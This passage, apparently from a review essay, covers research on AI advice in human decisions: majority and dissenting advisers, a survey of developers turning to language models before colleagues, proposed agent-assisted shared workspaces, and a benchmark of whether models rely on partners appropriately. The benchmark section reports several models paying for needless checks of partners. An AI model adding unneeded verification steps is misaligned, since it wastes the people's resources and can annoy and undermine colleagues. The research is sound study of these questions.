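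If three such advisers made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 84 per cent. But these models had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on income (74 per cent compared with 71) and dating (a median of 68 compared with 64), but not on reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task.

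The next table covers people with three advisers. It uses the two ratios from Schemmer's team, with the majority's answer counted as the AI's.

| | Switched to a correct majority (RAIR): all three agreed | RAIR: one dissented | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority (RSR): all three agreed | RSR: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
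| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting model made people much more likely to keep their own correct answers, but also much less likely to accept correct advice. Dissent made people rely more on their own judgment, but it did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad. When five advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, examined a language model that argues the other side in a group's discussion. If groups respond to dissent as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did, a devil's advocate that objects to everything would make them less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. It would work better if it objected to bad advice more often than to good advice.

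### Asking the model before asking a colleague

People may also stop comparing their interpretations with each other. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries about how they use language models. Most would not put generated code into a live product without human review. But about half often turned to the model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority reported often ignoring coworkers or meetings and trusting the model to complete their work.

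Code review protects a team against faulty code, but it doesn't replace everything people learn by asking each other questions. In a hypothetical case, an engineer who asks a colleague why a payment system retries three times might learn that a fourth attempt once charged customers twice. The colleague would also learn that someone is about to change the system. If the engineer instead asked a model with access only to the code, the answer could explain how the retries work but wouldn't include the incident, and the colleague wouldn't find out about the change.

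The survey can't show whether this loss is happening. Respondents answered it only once, so it provides no evidence of a trend, and it did not measure what their teams knew. The question about coworkers also combined ignoring people with trusting the model, though someone might do only one of these.

Another reason for caution about the high figures is that some people may have ticked high numbers throughout, which would inflate their answers about colleagues as well as those about addiction. On most of the addiction questions, such as whether people became irritable without the model, more than half answered "often" or "very often". Yet when they described a day without it in their own words, few mentioned any emotional reaction, and 35 expected little or no effect. One would switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

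### Proposals for tracing who interpreted what

Guan and Rieh propose a shared workspace that records how each interpretation developed. They want it to follow five principles:

- It should represent information at several levels, from raw data to hypotheses.
- It should help people notice what they do not yet understand.
- It should encourage them to question and reorganise material rather than accept finished conclusions.
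- It should let them trace and justify how they reached an interpretation.
- It should make everyone's contributions visible and open to revision.

In their example, a financial analyst suspects that shares in one sector fall when credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) widen. She works in a private space with a "partner agent", an AI that suggests a data source she has missed and points out that she has not accounted for times when spreads widened but shares did not fall. She narrows her hypothesis and submits it to the team.

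A "shared space agent" then proposes where it fits among the team's existing ideas and links it to a colleague's work on the wider economy. An "orchestrator agent" records that she wrote it and which evidence she used. When another colleague submits a rival hypothesis based on company earnings, the workspace keeps both so the team can compare the evidence before choosing.

Such a record could solve the manager's problem by showing that all three endorsements came from one model. It would be less useful for judging how well anyone had checked an answer. A log can show that the analyst opened a document for four minutes, but not whether she understood it. The record would also have to include the partner agent's suggestions. If it listed the hypothesis as hers alone, her colleagues would not know that an AI had found its main weakness, and might ask the same AI for a second opinion.

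When the shared space agent links two ideas, it adds another interpretation for people to check, and a busy team may never ask why the ideas were linked. Guan and Rieh would let people reject or reverse the agent's proposals, but that option may not be enough. Penda's clinicians in Kenya left many alerts unresolved until managers coached them.

Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry that an AI's interpretation will replace people's own if it arrives while their ideas are still vague. For example, an AI that links clues into a confident story could steer detectives before they have examined the evidence. They present this as an open question and have no data. Chiang's groups give the concern some support, because they used the algorithm's prediction as their starting point. An experiment could test it directly by varying when groups see the AI's view.

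Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking*, draw on group awareness tools, which show members what the others know or think, and on the conflicts between ideas that these tools can reveal. Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, wants designers to plan for much larger and looser networks, such as the people and systems that respond to several overlapping crises. Many frameworks for controlling machines assume one operator and one machine. People in a crisis may also still be working out their goals, so Comes argues that AI should keep several interpretations open instead of optimising for a fixed target. This is a drawback in an emergency, when a team may need to settle on one account quickly, as the smokejumpers did.

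### Whether AI relies on its partners appropriately

In a mixed team, an AI also has to decide when to accept a person's work and when to check it. The AI in Everett's trial got this wrong when it repeated clinicians' diagnoses. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 324 simulated collaborations. In each, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help or take over.

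The prompt stated how reliable the partners were likely to be and what each action and mistake would cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly:

expected total cost = expected cost now + expected cost of the best later choices

The second term depends on what the model learns from its first choice. In one scenario, a model could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, but the result would reduce later costs by only 0.046 on average, an average net loss of about 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models paid for it.

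Learning can also justify a choice that is worse at first. In another scenario, two advisers recommended different routes. Reserving both routes had a slightly lower cost in the first round than relying on one adviser (1.837 compared with 1.860), but it revealed only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser revealed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

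| Model | All three decisions best | Bought a test when none was worthwhile | Accepted a higher first cost when learning justified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | – | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 of 32 | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 of 32 | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | – | 0 of 15 |

(A dash means the paper's text gives no separate count.) The other three models made all three decisions correctly in 56.5 to 77.8 per cent of scenarios. Needless testing was not simply a sign of valuing information. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 always bought a useful audit when the prompt offered one, but never chose the division of work that would have given it as much information.

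The researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's condition in 24 scenarios. With this information, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Accurate information about a partner's reliability does not ensure good decisions about when to rely on them, either for models or for people who see an AI's accuracy score.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a model can rely on partners almost perfectly when it knows the rules. But no real people took part, and each model attempted each scenario only once. At work, a model would have to estimate a colleague's reliability from a few past reports, some of which another model may have written. Needless checks could also do more harm than the benchmark's fees reflect if they annoyed the colleague or made them less careful.
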